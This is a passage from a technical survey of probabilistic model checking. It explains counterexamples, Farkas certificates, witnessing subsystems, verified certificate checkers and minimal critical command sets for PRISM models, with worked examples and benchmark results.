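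The algorithm stores the paths in a tree in which states and actions alternate. Each leaf holds the probability of its path. An action node gets the sum of its children's values, since chance can lead to any of them. A state node gets the maximum, since the scheduler has to choose one action, and on a tie the algorithm picks the action with fewer paths. The value at the root is the highest probability that any scheduler can get from the paths found so far. A new path changes only the values between its leaf and the root, so the update takes little computation.

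An example from Ábrahám and colleagues shows how the best scheduler can change during the search. In state s₀, action α leads to s₁ and action β to s₂. From s₁ the system fails with probability 0.5 and returns to s₀ with probability 0.4. From s₂ it fails with probability 0.4 and returns with probability 0.5. The bound is 0.75. If we write each path as the actions it takes in s₀, the search finds:

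| Path | Probability | Value at the root |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| β | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| β, α | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| α, α | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| β, β | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| α, β | 0.16 | 0.7 |
| β, β, α | 0.125 | 0.725 |
| α, β, α | 0.1 | 0.76 |

The eight path probabilities add up to 1.935, which is too large to be a probability. After seven paths, the best scheduler begins with β, and its paths total 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.725. With the eighth path, the best scheduler becomes one that begins with α, whose three paths total 0.76, and the search stops. Aljazzar and Leue call the other five paths noise.

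A scheduler that always picks α gives a better counterexample than this set, also with three paths but with a total probability of 0.78. K* has not yet found the third of those paths, which has probability 0.08. Aljazzar and Leue concede that paths not yet found might make a better counterexample, but argue that they are too improbable to matter much for debugging. In their experiments, they saw no loss of quality compared with fixing the scheduler first.

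They compared this direct search with two versions of the fix-first procedure, one using Eppstein's algorithm on the induced chain and the other using K*. In both, choosing the scheduler took most of the running time. On the smallest version of Zeroconf, the address protocol from the earlier tests, the Eppstein version took 19.1 seconds to find a counterexample covering 10 percent of the failure probability, including 16.2 seconds to compute and store the induced chain.

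The direct search works better when the scheduler has fewer choices to make. In Zeroconf, fixing the scheduler removed about half of all transitions, and the direct search spent most of its time on paths that used those transitions, so few of the paths it found fitted a single scheduler. In the file-transfer protocol, 98 percent of the transitions remained, and almost all the paths it found were usable. Aljazzar and Leue therefore recommend the direct search for large models with few choices, or where a small part of the failure probability is enough.

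No choice of scheduler helps if the individual paths are too improbable. In one version of the file-transfer protocol, 5,588 paths accounted for only 1 percent of the failure probability, and none of the three methods could refute high bounds in a realistic time.

### Witnesses for minimum probabilities

The counterexamples so far prove that some scheduler exceeds a bound. Funke and colleagues also define witnesses for statements about every scheduler, such as "whatever the driver does, the vehicle arrives safely with probability at least 0.5". The witness for this statement is a subsystem in which the minimum probability of safe arrival, over all schedulers, is still at least 0.5. Funke and colleagues knew of no earlier work on witnesses of this kind.

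For these witnesses, each kept state must retain all its actions. A subsystem may drop individual transitions, whose probability then goes to the fail state, but it may not drop a whole action. With the original two actions, the minimum crash probability is 0.08. If we kept start, ice and crash but deleted "careful", the minimum in the remaining part would be 0.20, and we could wrongly conclude that every driver, including the careful one, crashes with probability at least 0.15. Deleting an action removes an option, which can raise a minimum but never a maximum, so Funke and colleagues allow it for maximum probabilities.

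A minimum witness can explain why a model is safe. With done as the goal and crash as the failure, paths that use only the states start, ice and done reach the goal with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.50 under "fast" and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.92 under "careful". The minimum is 0.50, so no driver crashes with probability above 0.50, even if the ramp always leads to a crash. Anyone checking this guarantee can therefore ignore the ramp.

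The integer program is also simpler, because the solver doesn't have to choose a scheduler. The constraint on p(s) must hold for every action, so the program has one inequality per action and needs neither action variables nor the terms that switch constraints off. Finding a minimal witness is still NP-complete, since a Markov chain is an MDP with one action per state and the problem is already that hard for chains.

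### When the scheduler needs a memory

In the example with α and β, the scheduler that the search returns picks α on the first visit to s₀, β on the second and α on the third, so it is not memoryless. A critical subsystem never requires a scheduler with memory. The states we keep form an MDP of their own, and some memoryless deterministic scheduler attains its maximum probability, so restricting the choice to such schedulers never forces us to keep an extra state. The restriction also keeps the result readable. As Ábrahám and colleagues define it, the induced chain of a general scheduler has one state for every finite path, but for a memoryless deterministic scheduler it can be reduced to the states of the original model.

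When a counterexample is a set of paths, a scheduler with memory can need fewer paths than one without. Suppose an attacker can probe a system or try to force it. A probe succeeds with probability 0.2, and after a failed probe the attacker can try again. Forcing succeeds with probability 0.5, but a failure locks the attacker out for good. The probability that the attacker ever gets in must be at most 0.55. Forcing at once gives 0.5, which is within the bound. Probing forever succeeds with probability 1, but it takes four paths to exceed the bound, with a total of 0.59. An attacker who probes once and then forces if the probe fails needs only two paths, with a total of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

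With a step limit, a counterexample can require a scheduler with memory. Suppose the requirement is that the attacker gets in within two steps with probability at most 0.55. Probing and then forcing still violates it. Always forcing gives 0.5, always probing gives 0.36, and choosing between them at random with fixed odds gives at most about 0.51. So every memoryless scheduler meets the bound, yet the MDP violates it. The scheduler in the counterexample must depend on how many steps remain. If we give each state one copy for every number of remaining steps, a memoryless scheduler suffices, but the model grows by a factor equal to the number of copies.

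Some schedulers use memory they don't need. In an example by Aljazzar and Leue, the scheduler decides the order in which two identical processes take steps, and the probability of a crash within three steps must not exceed 0.09. Their search stores 14 paths and selects three compatible ones with a total probability of 0.095. The selected scheduler moves the second process first and, if this changes nothing, moves the first process next, even though the system is still in the same state. Since the processes are identical, moving the second one again would have worked just as well.

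A scheduler can also need memory when a requirement has several objectives. Suppose the attacker is now inside and at each step can either read a file and stay, or leave and end the attack. The requirement is that no attacker can be certain both to read the file and to get away. A deterministic memoryless attacker either reads forever or leaves at once, so it achieves only one of the two. A memoryless attacker that reads with probability q < 1 at each step and otherwise leaves is certain to get away eventually, but has only probability q of ever reading the file. An attacker that reads once and then leaves is certain to do both. A counterexample to this requirement therefore has to specify a scheduler with at least one bit of memory, which records whether the attacker has read the file.

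## Farkas certificates and the subsystems they encode

Checking a critical subsystem means solving its equations, so it gives little protection against a bug or a rounding error in the model checker. A certificate is a proof checkable by a much simpler program. Funke and colleagues derived certificates for reachability bounds, and checking one takes about one multiplication per transition. These certificates also identify critical subsystems. They are called Farkas certificates after a lemma about linear inequalities that the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas published in 1902.

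### Farkas' lemma

Let M be a matrix and c a vector. Farkas' lemma states that exactly one of the following is true:

- There is a vector z ≥ 0 with Mz ≤ c.
- There is a vector w ≥ 0 with wM ≥ 0 and wc < 0.

A list of linear inequalities in non-negative unknowns has a solution unless we can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them to get an inequality that cannot hold. For example, x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2 have no common solution, because adding them with multipliers w = (1, 1) gives 0 ≤ −1.

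The two statements can't both be true, because that would give 0 ≤ wMz ≤ wc < 0. The harder part of the lemma is that one of them is always true. So if a system has no solution, the multipliers w are a short proof of this.

### The vehicle as a matrix

To apply the lemma, we write the model as a matrix A and a vector b, leaving out the two final states. A has one column per state and one row per pair of a state and an action. In the row for state s and action α, the entry for s itself is 1 − P(s, α, s), and the entry for any other state t is −P(s, α, t). The vector b holds the probability of moving directly to the target, which for the vehicle is the crash state. In the version without choices, this gives:

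```
          start    ice    ramp       b
start       1     −0.5    −0.3       0
ice         0      0.5     0         0.2
ramp        0      0       1         0.5
```

Let z assign a number to each state. The first row of Az ≤ b is then z(start) ≤ 0.5·z(ice) + 0.3·z(ramp), the same constraint as in the integer program for critical subsystems.

As before, Funke and colleagues assume that one of the two final states stays reachable under every scheduler, so every run ends with probability 1. Suppose that Az ≤ b, and fix any scheduler. Applying the inequalities n times shows that z(start) is at most the probability of a crash within n steps, plus a remainder for the runs that are still going. The remainder shrinks to zero as n grows, so z(start) is at most the crash probability. This holds for every scheduler, so z(start) is a lower bound on the minimum crash probability. If Az ≥ b, the same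 argument with the inequalities reversed shows that z(start) is an upper bound on the maximum.

### When the claim is that some scheduler exists

To refute "at most λ", however, we must prove that some scheduler exceeds λ, and this is where Farkas' lemma is needed. Let δ be the vector with 1 for the initial state and 0 elsewhere. The maximum probability exceeds λ exactly when no z ≥ 0 satisfies both Az ≥ b and z(start) ≤ λ, because such a z would prove the opposite. In the form that the lemma requires, the unsolvable system is

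−Az ≤ −b and δz ≤ λ.

The lemma then provides multipliers y ≥ 0 for the first group of inequalities and t ≥ 0 for the last one, with

yA ≤ tδ and yb > tλ.

If t were 0, we would have yA ≤ 0 and yb > 0. But the vector p of maximum probabilities satisfies Ap ≥ b, so yb ≤ yAp ≤ 0, which contradicts yb > 0. We can therefore divide by t and get yA ≤ δ and yb > λ.

Checking that such a y proves the claim takes one line: yb ≤ yAp ≤ δp, and δp is the maximum probability from the initial state. The remaining case, in which some scheduler stays below a bound, works the same way with the inequalities reversed. Funke and colleagues thus arrive at four kinds of certificate:

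| Claim about reaching the target | Certificate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| every scheduler: at least λ (minimum ≥ λ) | z, one number per state | Az ≤ b, z(start) ≥ λ |
| some scheduler: at least λ (maximum ≥ λ) | y ≥ 0, one number per state and action | yA ≤ δ, yb ≥ λ |
| some scheduler: at most λ (minimum ≤ λ) | y ≥ 0, one number per state and action | yA ≥ δ, yb ≤ λ |
| every scheduler: at most λ (maximum ≤ λ) | z, one number per state | Az ≥ b, z(start) ≤ λ |

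For strict bounds, the last inequality in each row becomes strict. In every row, a certificate exists exactly when the claim is true.

A certificate from the fourth row proves that a safety requirement holds, which neither a path set nor a critical subsystem can do. For the vehicle, z = (0.35, 0.4, 0.5) proves that the crash probability is at most 0.35.

### Two certificates checked by hand

In a Markov chain, the minimum and the maximum are equal, so we can prove a lower bound with either kind of vector. For the vehicle, we can use z = (0.2, 0.4, 0) and y = (1, 1, 0), with entries ordered start, ice, ramp.

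```
Az ≤ b      start:  0.2 − 0.5·0.4 − 0.3·0  =  0     ≤ 0
            ice:    0.5·0.4                =  0.2   ≤ 0.2
            ramp:   1·0                    =  0     ≤ 0.5
            z(start) = 0.2

yA ≤ δ      start:  1·1                    =  1     ≤ 1
            ice:    −0.5·1 + 0.5·1         =  0     ≤ 0
            ramp:   −0.3·1 + 1·0           = −0.3   ≤ 0
            yb = 0·1 + 0.2·1 + 0.5·0       =  0.2
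```

Both vectors prove that the vehicle crashes with probability at least 0.2, so both refute the limit of 0.18.

The entries of y are expected numbers of visits. Each trip begins once in start. Half of all trips reach the ice and stay there for two steps on average, so the ice gets an average of one visit per trip. The condition yA ≤ δ requires that no state has more visits than arrivals. A state may have fewer, and this certificate leaves out the arrivals at the ramp. Each visit to the ice leads directly to a crash with probability 0.2, so the total is 0.2.

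The difference between the two kinds of vector appears once the driver can choose between "fast" and "careful". The action "careful" adds the row (1, −0.2, 0) to A and a 0 to b. The vector z now fails, because 0.2 − 0.2·0.4 = 0.12 is greater than 0. It has to fail, since a careful driver crashes with probability only 0.08. But y remains valid if we set its new entry to 0, because y only certifies that some driver crashes often enough.

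A valid y therefore also specifies a scheduler, which picks each action in a state with probability proportional to the action's entry in y. For a driver who tosses a coin to choose between "fast" and "careful", the entries are 0.5 for each of these actions, 0.7 for the ice and 0.15 for the ramp. The driver's crash probability is then yb = 0.2·0.7 + 0.5·0.15 = 0.215.

### Reading a subsystem off the zeros

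The support of a vector is the set of its positive entries. In both certificates for the vehicle, these are the entries for the states start and ice. These two states and the crash state are the states of the smallest critical subsystem.

Funke and colleagues prove that, for minimum probabilities, a set R of states forms a witnessing subsystem for "at least λ" if and only if some non-negative certificate z has its support inside R. For maximum probabilities, they prove the same for certificates y and sets of state-action pairs.

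If a certificate has its support in R, deleting the states outside R removes only zero terms, so the remaining entries form a valid certificate for the subsystem. Conversely, we can turn a witnessing subsystem on R into a certificate by computing the probabilities inside it and assigning 0 to every deleted state. Each deleted state satisfies its inequality, which only requires 0 to be at most some non-negative number. For the subsystem of start and ice, this gives z = (0.2, 0.4, 0). The support may be smaller than R, since R can contain states that contribute nothing.

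Finding a small subsystem thus becomes a geometric problem. The non-negative certificates for a threshold λ form a polytope, a bounded solid with flat faces. For the vehicle and a threshold of 0.18, the polytope of vectors z has six corners:

| start | ice | ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

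The ramp's entry is zero in the first three corners. The ice's entry is not zero in any corner, because the ramp alone gives a probability of only 0.15. A corner with the most zeros always corresponds to a minimal witnessing subsystem. For maximum probabilities, such a corner has exactly one action with a positive value in each state of the subsystem, so the scheduler it describes is deterministic and memoryless.

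The obvious algorithm lists all corners and picks the one with the most zeros. Funke and colleagues tried this with the mathematics package SageMath, but the approach did not scale to models with many states. They also found no tool for listing corners that took advantage of the many zeros in the matrix A.

### The integer program and a faster substitute

An integer program can search for the zeros instead. For Markov chains, it is essentially the program of Wimmer and colleagues, with a variable σ(s) for each state that is either 0 or 1:

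minimize Σ σ(s), subject to Az ≤ b, z(start) ≥ λ, 0 ≤ z ≤ σ.

For maximum probabilities, the new program uses y instead of z and needs no constraints that switch actions on and off. But the entries of y are visit counts, which can exceed 1, so the last condition becomes y ≤ K·σ, where K is an upper bound on all entries of y. Maximizing the sum of these entries with an ordinary linear program gives a suitable K.

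K can be large. The machine that fails once in a hundred rounds makes 100 visits to its working state on average, so K has to be at least 100. If the solver temporarily allows fractions, a state with one visit adds at most 0.01 to the count of states, so the resulting lower bound on the number of states is weak.

Since finding a minimal subsystem is NP-complete, Funke and colleagues also propose the quotient-sum heuristic, which solves only ordinary linear programs:

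1. Give every entry the weight 1 and find the certificate with the lowest weighted sum.
2. Change the weight of each positive entry v to 1/v, and give every zero entry a very large weight.
3. Solve the linear program again with the new weights, and repeat as often as desired.

Small entries get large weights, so the next solution tends to avoid them. Suppose only one trip in ten reached the ramp, instead of three. With y-vectors and a threshold of 0.18, the first linear program returns (0.72, 0.72, 0.072), which uses the ramp. The new weights are 1.39, 1.39 and 13.9. Under them, the old solution has a weighted sum of exactly 3, with each positive entry contributing 1. The vector (0.9, 0.9, 0) has a weighted sum of only 2.5, so the second linear program drops the ramp.

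For the original vehicle, the same procedure never removes the ramp. Its first solution is (0.514, 0.514, 0.154), which again has an objective value of 3 after reweighting, while avoiding the ramp now gives 3.5, so every further round returns the same vector. With z-vectors, the first linear program returns (0.18, 0.36, 0), which is minimal. So even for a Markov chain, the heuristic's result can depend on which of the two polytopes it searches.

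### Tests against COMICS

Funke and colleagues compared the heuristic with the global and local search of COMICS on two Markov chains. One modeled the Crowds protocol with 5 members and 8 sessions, and the other, with 15,875 states, modeled a retransmission protocol for file transfers. They varied the threshold from 0 to the true probability and limited each run to 30 minutes.

COMICS needed much more time and memory for higher thresholds. On the retransmission protocol, local search reported an error for every threshold from 0.000021 upwards, and global search ran out of memory at 0.000026. The heuristic never used more than 200 MB.

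On each model, one version of the heuristic found smaller subsystems than COMICS. The z-polytope version worked better for Crowds, and the y-polytope version worked better for the retransmission protocol. Funke and colleagues could not predict which version would work better, so it makes sense to run both, which the short running times allow.

On a smaller Crowds model, the first reweighting made a clear difference, but later ones had almost no effect. The first reweighting also sometimes caused the heuristic to return a smaller subsystem when the threshold was raised. Since a subsystem that meets a higher threshold also meets every lower one, the heuristic had in those cases missed a smaller subsystem at the lower threshold.

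The exact integer programs timed out on almost all instances of the two chains. For MDPs, the tests used a consensus protocol with 528 states and a protocol for shared data channels with 36,850. The heuristic always finished within five minutes, but the integer programs finished only for minimum probabilities on the consensus protocol. On that protocol, the new program for maximum probabilities found bounds on the minimal size similar to those from the older program with switches. On the channel protocol, it found somewhat smaller subsystems. In every test series except maximum probabilities on the consensus protocol, the heuristic found subsystems at least as small as the best ones the integer programs found before time ran out.

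Funke and colleagues then verified the subsystems with PRISM. In fewer than 0.5 percent of cases, PRISM reported a deviation from the threshold, always below 10⁻⁸. They attribute these deviations to the floating-point arithmetic that both PRISM and the solvers use. An error of that size hardly matters for debugging, but it matters for a proof, because a certificate is invalid if it fails even one inequality narrowly.

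### SWITSS and the price of a tolerance

*SWITSS* (Jantsch, Harder and colleagues, 2020) turned the prototype into a tool. The tool reads a model in PRISM's language or as a list of transitions and computes subsystems exactly or with the heuristic. A separate module generates and checks all four kinds of certificate. Users can also minimize the number of labels in a subsystem instead of states, for instance to involve as few components of a larger system as possible.

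The tool also lets the heuristic start with different weights. Instead of 1 for every entry, it can use the inverse of each state's expected number of visits or of its probability of reaching the target, which penalizes unimportant states from the start. This gave smaller subsystems in fewer rounds for Markov chains, but the results for MDPs were mixed. Five rounds on a data-channel model with 66,720 states took at most about eight and a half minutes, while the exact method reached its 20-minute limit on all four of the larger test models.

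Solvers return rounded numbers, so a correct certificate can fail the exact check. SWITSS therefore accepts a tolerance t and checks, for example, Az ≤ b + t and z(start) + t ≥ λ. Passing this check proves less than passing the exact one, because an error of t in every inequality can raise z(start) above the true probability by up to t times the expected number of steps in a run.

For short runs that is negligible. But a system that never fails might, in each step, shut down safely with probability 10⁻⁹ and otherwise carry on. Its only inequality is 10⁻⁹ · z ≤ 0, so z has to be 0. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, however, z = 1 passes, which would wrongly certify that the system is certain to fail. Jantsch and colleagues planned to look for robust certificates that pass with t = 0, for example by choosing vectors away from the boundary of the polytope.

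### Several requirements at once

A requirement may combine several probabilities. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) gives the example of asking whether a system can reach its goal with probability at least 0.9 while meeting an error with probability at most 0.2. The paper extends Farkas certificates to such queries, for claims about some scheduler or all schedulers, with the bounds joined by "and" or "or".

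When the property is that some scheduler meets several lower bounds at once, the vector b becomes a matrix T with one column for each target, and λ becomes a list of thresholds. The conditions are then yA ≤ δ and yT ≥ λ.

Suppose a test team wants the vehicle to crash in at least 20 percent of trips and to arrive in at least 75 percent. The fast driver arrives in only 65 percent, and the careful driver crashes in only 8 percent. The coin-tossing driver meets both goals, and the vector from before proves it. It gives a crash probability of 0.215, and for arrivals

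0.2·0.5 + 0.8·0.5 + 0.3·0.7 + 0.5·0.15 = 0.785.

The positive entries again mark a witnessing subsystem. In this case it is the whole model, and the scheduler has to randomize.

Baier and colleagues also handle invariants, which require a run to stay within a set of states forever, and bounds on the long-run average of a reward. For combinations of reachability and invariants, they extend the model with a record of the sets a run has visited. They then merge each maximal end component, a largest possible group of states in which a scheduler can keep the system forever, into a single state with an extra action that represents staying there forever. This turns an invariant into an ordinary reachability condition. Finally, they translate the scheduler and the subsystem back to the original model. The scheduler may need a very large memory because the record can grow exponentially with the number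 of requirements.

In 2025, Baier, Chau and colleagues extended the approach to ω-regular properties, which can describe what happens infinitely often. For example, no finite path can prove that "the vehicle keeps returning to its depot". The usual method runs the model alongside an automaton that tracks the property, then computes the probability of reaching an end component in which the automaton accepts. A proof of the result must also establish which groups of states are end components, so their certificates cover this step.

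### Fixed-point certificates and a verified checker

All these certificates work only if end components are absent or have been removed. If the done state stayed in the vehicle's matrix, its row would contain only zeros. The condition Az ≤ b would then allow z(done) = 1, and the certificate could count safe arrivals as crashes. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. They also point out that Farkas certificates had no formally verified checker.

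Their certificates use value iteration. For a vector x of probabilities, let B(x) be the result of one round, which assigns each state the highest average of x over the successors of any of its actions (or the lowest, for minimum probabilities). If B(x) ≤ x, then x is an upper bound on the true probabilities in any finite MDP, because value iteration from below never rises above x.

A certificate for a lower bound needs a rank r(s) for each state as well as x ≤ B(x), because the done state satisfies that inequality with x = 1. The rank bounds the state's distance to the target. In a Markov chain, the target has rank 0, and the rank of any other state must be at least 1 plus the lowest rank among its successors. A state outside the target may have x(s) > 0 only if its rank is finite. For the vehicle, crash has rank 0, ice 1 and start 2. The done state leads only to itself, so its rank must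 be at least 1 plus itself. Only an infinite rank satisfies this, so x(done) must be 0.

For a lower bound on the maximum probability in an MDP, the check considers only actions whose average value of x over successor states is at least x(s). This restriction handles the driver who can wait in the start state forever. If x(start) = 1, only "wait" meets the condition, and it leads back to start, so the rank is infinite and the check fails. If x(start) = 0.35, "fast" also meets the condition, and the rank is 2.

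Chatterjee and colleagues formalized the soundness proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated a certificate checker from them. The checker uses exact fractions, so it needs no tolerance for rounding errors. They also extended Storm to produce the certificates, and the checks exposed bugs in their implementation.

Policy iteration with exact fractions produced only valid certificates. Ordinary interval iteration, which computes a lower and an upper bound in floating-point numbers, produced many invalid ones, because rounding to the nearest number can make a value slightly violate its inequality. Chatterjee and colleagues tested two remedies. One always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The other moves each value only part of the way towards its update, which makes the steps less sensitive to rounding. The best floating-point variant combined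 both remedies. Together, this variant and exact policy iteration certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances.

Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as plain policy iteration and about 1.5 to 4 times as long as interval iteration alone. The verified checker usually finished within 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states, and spent much of that time reading the files. Above ten million states, Storm usually ran out of time before producing a certificate. Verification begins only after Storm has built the MDP, so if Storm translates the model's source text incorrectly, the certificate will be a valid proof about the wrong model.

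## Counterexamples as sets of program commands

Certificates and critical subsystems refer to individual states, but engineers write a short program of commands, from which the model checker generates the states. One benchmark in *Fast Debugging of PRISM Models*, by Dehnert, Jansen and colleagues, is a wireless network model with about five million states, but only 52 commands matter for the tested property. When such a model violates a bound, the engineer has to edit the commands, so it makes sense to look for a counterexample among them.

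### Modules and guarded commands

A program in PRISM's language consists of modules. Each module has variables with finite ranges and a list of guarded commands. The vehicle needs one variable and three commands:

```
module vehicle
  place : [0..4] init 0;   // 0 start, 1 ice, 2 ramp, 3 crash, 4 done

  [] place=0 -> 0.5:(place'=1) + 0.3:(place'=2) + 0.2:(place'=4);
  [] place=1 -> 0.5:(place'=1) + 0.2:(place'=3) + 0.3:(place'=4);
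  [] place=2 -> 0.5:(place'=3) + 0.5:(place'=4);
endmodule
```

The condition before the arrow is the guard. The branches follow the arrow, each with a probability and an update, where `place'` is the new value of `place`. A state of the model is an assignment of values to all variables, and a command produces a transition in every state where its guard holds. If several guards hold in a state of an MDP, the scheduler chooses one of their commands. If none holds, as in the crash and done states, the system stays in that state.

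The square brackets can contain an action name, which lets modules take a step together. Dehnert and colleagues use an example with two modules, shown here with more descriptive variable names. The labels c1 to c6 are not part of the language.

```
module coin
  flipped : bool init false;   heads : bool init false;

  c1  [flip]   !flipped          -> 0.5:(flipped'=true)&(heads'=true)
                                  + 0.5:(flipped'=true)&(heads'=false);
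  c2  [reset]  flipped & !heads  -> 1:(flipped'=false);
  c3  [proc]   flipped           -> 0.99:(flipped'=true) + 0.01:(heads'=true);
endmodule

module processor
  processed : bool init false;

  c4  [proc]   !processed        -> 1:(processed'=true);
  c5  [loop]   processed         -> 1:(processed'=true);
  c6  [reset]  true              -> 1:(processed'=false);
endmodule
```

Both modules have commands with the action `proc`, so neither module can execute one alone. The guards of c3 and c4 must both hold, and the two commands then act as one, with the probabilities of their branches multiplied:

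```
[proc]  flipped & !processed -> 0.99:(flipped'=true)&(processed'=true)
                              + 0.01:(heads'=true)&(processed'=true);
```

The action `flip` occurs only in the coin module, so c1 runs on its own. The system flips a coin and then processes some data. The fault is in c3, where processing turns tails into heads with probability 0.01.

### What makes a set of commands critical

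A set of commands is critical if the program still violates the bound after we delete all other commands. A critical set is minimal if no critical set has fewer commands. As with subsystems, deleting commands can't raise the maximum probability of reaching a bad state.

Suppose the probability that the coin shows heads after processing must be at most 0.5. The commands c1, c3 and c4 are enough to break this bound. The coin lands on heads with probability 0.5 and stays there. After tails, the processing error adds 0.5 × 0.01, which brings the total to 0.505. Every path to the bad state uses all three commands, so this set is minimal.

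These three commands are no longer enough for a bound of 0.6. The scheduler has to undo each flip that comes up tails and try again, which also requires c2 and c6. It then reaches heads with probability 1. The minimal set grows to five commands, all except c5. Ábrahám and colleagues use the same program and place the switch to the larger set at a bound of 0.5, but it happens at 0.505.

### A long corridor and a short route

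The smallest set of commands need not generate the smallest set of states. Consider a robot that can fall down a shaft in two ways:

```
module robot
  x : [0..105] init 0;     // 101 is the fall, 105 is safe

  a  []  x=0            -> 0.2:(x'=1) + 0.2:(x'=102) + 0.6:(x'=105);
  b  []  x>0 & x<=100   -> 1:(x'=x+1);
  c  []  x=102          -> 1:(x'=103);
  d  []  x=103          -> 1:(x'=104);
  e  []  x=104          -> 1:(x'=101);
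endmodule
```

Command b moves the robot through a corridor of 100 cells. Commands c, d and e take it through a doorway, a lift and a landing. Let the bound be 0.1:

| Route to the fall | States | Commands | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 102 | 2 (a, b) | 0.2 |
| lift | 5 | 4 (a, c, d, e) | 0.2 |

A search for the fewest states returns the lift, while a search for the fewest commands returns the corridor. A corridor of 10,000 cells would still need only one command. Each route breaks the bound by itself, so neither result is a complete diagnosis. Making only the corridor safe leaves a fall probability of 0.2, and the next check will return the lift. Changing command a could fix both routes.

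The same divergence occurs in real protocols. In 2013, Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues introduced critical command sets in *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* and compared them with state-level counterexamples. For a wireless network model with 28,598 states, the smallest critical subsystem they found had 121 states. The smallest command set they found had 33 commands and generated 25,708 states even after further simplification. For a FireWire protocol with 1,743 states, the two results were close, at 412 and 419 states.

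### An integer program with labels

To find a minimal command set, Wimmer and colleagues attach a label to every transition that lists the commands producing it. In the coin program, each `proc` transition has the label {c3, c4}. They then adapt the integer program for critical subsystems of MDPs so that it counts commands instead of states. The variable x(c) is 1 if the set contains command c, and σ(s, t) is 1 if the scheduler takes transition t in state s. The solver now minimizes Σ x(c) − ½ · p(s₀), where p(s₀) is again the failure probability from the initial state, and a new constraint connects the scheduler to the commands:

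σ(s, t) ≤ x(c) for every command c in the label of t.

This makes each command the solver uses count exactly once, regardless of how many states it produces transitions in. The other constraints largely carry over, including those that prevent a scheduler from looping forever, which c5 would otherwise allow.

For the coin program and a bound of 0.5, the scheduler takes `flip` first and `proc` after either result. The new constraint sets x(c1), x(c3) and x(c4) to 1. The failure probability is 0.01 after tails and 1 after heads, so p(s₀) can rise to 0.505. The objective is 3 − 0.2525 = 2.7475.

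The same program can find other kinds of counterexample if the commands are labeled differently. If all commands of a module share one label, the solver minimizes the number of modules in the counterexample. If a network consists of identical nodes, each command can share a label with its copies in the other nodes, and the label's weight is the number of copies. The counterexample then contains the same commands for every node, so a repair can keep the nodes identical.

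The problem is NP-complete. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues prove this in the journal version of *High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2015) by reducing the exact cover problem to it. That problem asks whether r sets of three elements can cover 3r elements. In the translated model, an element is chosen at random, the scheduler picks a set containing it, and the next transition requires that set's label. The bound is so close to 1 that every element must belong to a set whose label is selected, so a critical selection of r labels exists only if r sets cover all the elements.

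### Too many variables for a dozen commands

The solver often found a good set quickly but couldn't prove that it was minimal. On a coin-flipping consensus protocol with 784 states, it found a set of 9 commands, but after ten minutes it had proved only that at least 6 were necessary. This program has only 12 relevant commands, meaning commands that occur on some path to the target, so a model checker could test all 4,096 subsets.

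The integer program is slow here because it also contains a yes/no variable for almost every transition to represent the scheduler, which brings the total to 1,557 variables for this protocol. A model checker finds the best scheduler without yes/no variables, so Wimmer and colleagues suggested a search that branches only on the commands.

### Guess, check, exclude, repeat

Dehnert and colleagues divide the work between a model checker and a MaxSAT solver. A MaxSAT solver takes two lists of logical formulas and finds an assignment that satisfies all formulas in the first list and as many as possible in the second. Here the second list has one formula for each command, which requires leaving that command out. The solver therefore returns the smallest set of commands that the first list permits. The method works as follows:

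1. Analyse the model for conditions that every minimal set must satisfy, and put them in the first list.
2. Ask the solver for a smallest set that satisfies the list.
3. Delete all other commands and compute the maximum failure probability of the remaining program. If it exceeds the bound, stop.
4. Otherwise, find out what the set lacks, add a formula that excludes it and similar sets, and return to step 2.

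The first critical set is minimal because the solver proposes smaller sets first, and the added formulas never exclude a minimal one.

Step 1 can use several kinds of condition. Some commands occur on every path to the target, so every critical set contains them. Synchronization adds conditions such as "c3 requires c4". A command that doesn't lead directly to the target needs a possible successor, and a command that can't run in the initial state needs a predecessor. In the coin program, c3 can run only after a flip, so c3 requires c1.

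To see how the loop works, take the robot with a bound of 0.3, and suppose step 1 adds only the condition that the set must contain command a:

| Candidate | Probability | Formula added |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | a requires b, or all of c, d and e |
| a, b | 0.2 | a and b together require c, d and e |
| a, c, d, e | 0.2 | a, c, d and e together require b |
| a, b, c, d, e | 0.4 | none, since 0.4 exceeds the bound |

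After the first candidate fails, the program looks for places where the robot gets stuck but could still reach a fall in the full model. It finds cell 1 and the doorway. Every path from cell 1 to the fall uses b, and every path from the doorway uses c, d and e. The resulting formula excludes the candidate and six other sets, such as {a, c} and {a, d, e}, which fail for the same reason. The second formula also excludes seven sets. In total, the method checks four of the 16 sets that contain a.

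### Speed and size of the results

Dehnert and colleagues compared the two methods with a limit of 12 hours per run:

| Model | States | Relevant commands | Minimal set | Integer program | MaxSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus (2, 2) | 272 | 10 | 9 | over 12 h | 0.08 s |
| Consensus (4, 6) | 63,616 | 20 | 17 | over 12 h | 6,231 s |
| Consensus (6, 2) | 1,258,240 | 30 | unknown | over 12 h | over 12 h |
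| Shared channel (2, 4) | 7,958 | 38 | 36 | 31 s | 2.3 s |
| Shared channel (4, 2) | 761,962 | 68 | 53 | over 12 h | 18,272 s |
| FireWire (10) | 17,190 | 64 | 24 | 9,196 s | 90 s |
| Wireless LAN (2, 4) | 59,416 | 48 | 39 | over 12 h | 50 s |
| Wireless LAN (6, 6) | 5,007,670 | 52 | 43 | wrong result | 5,035 s |

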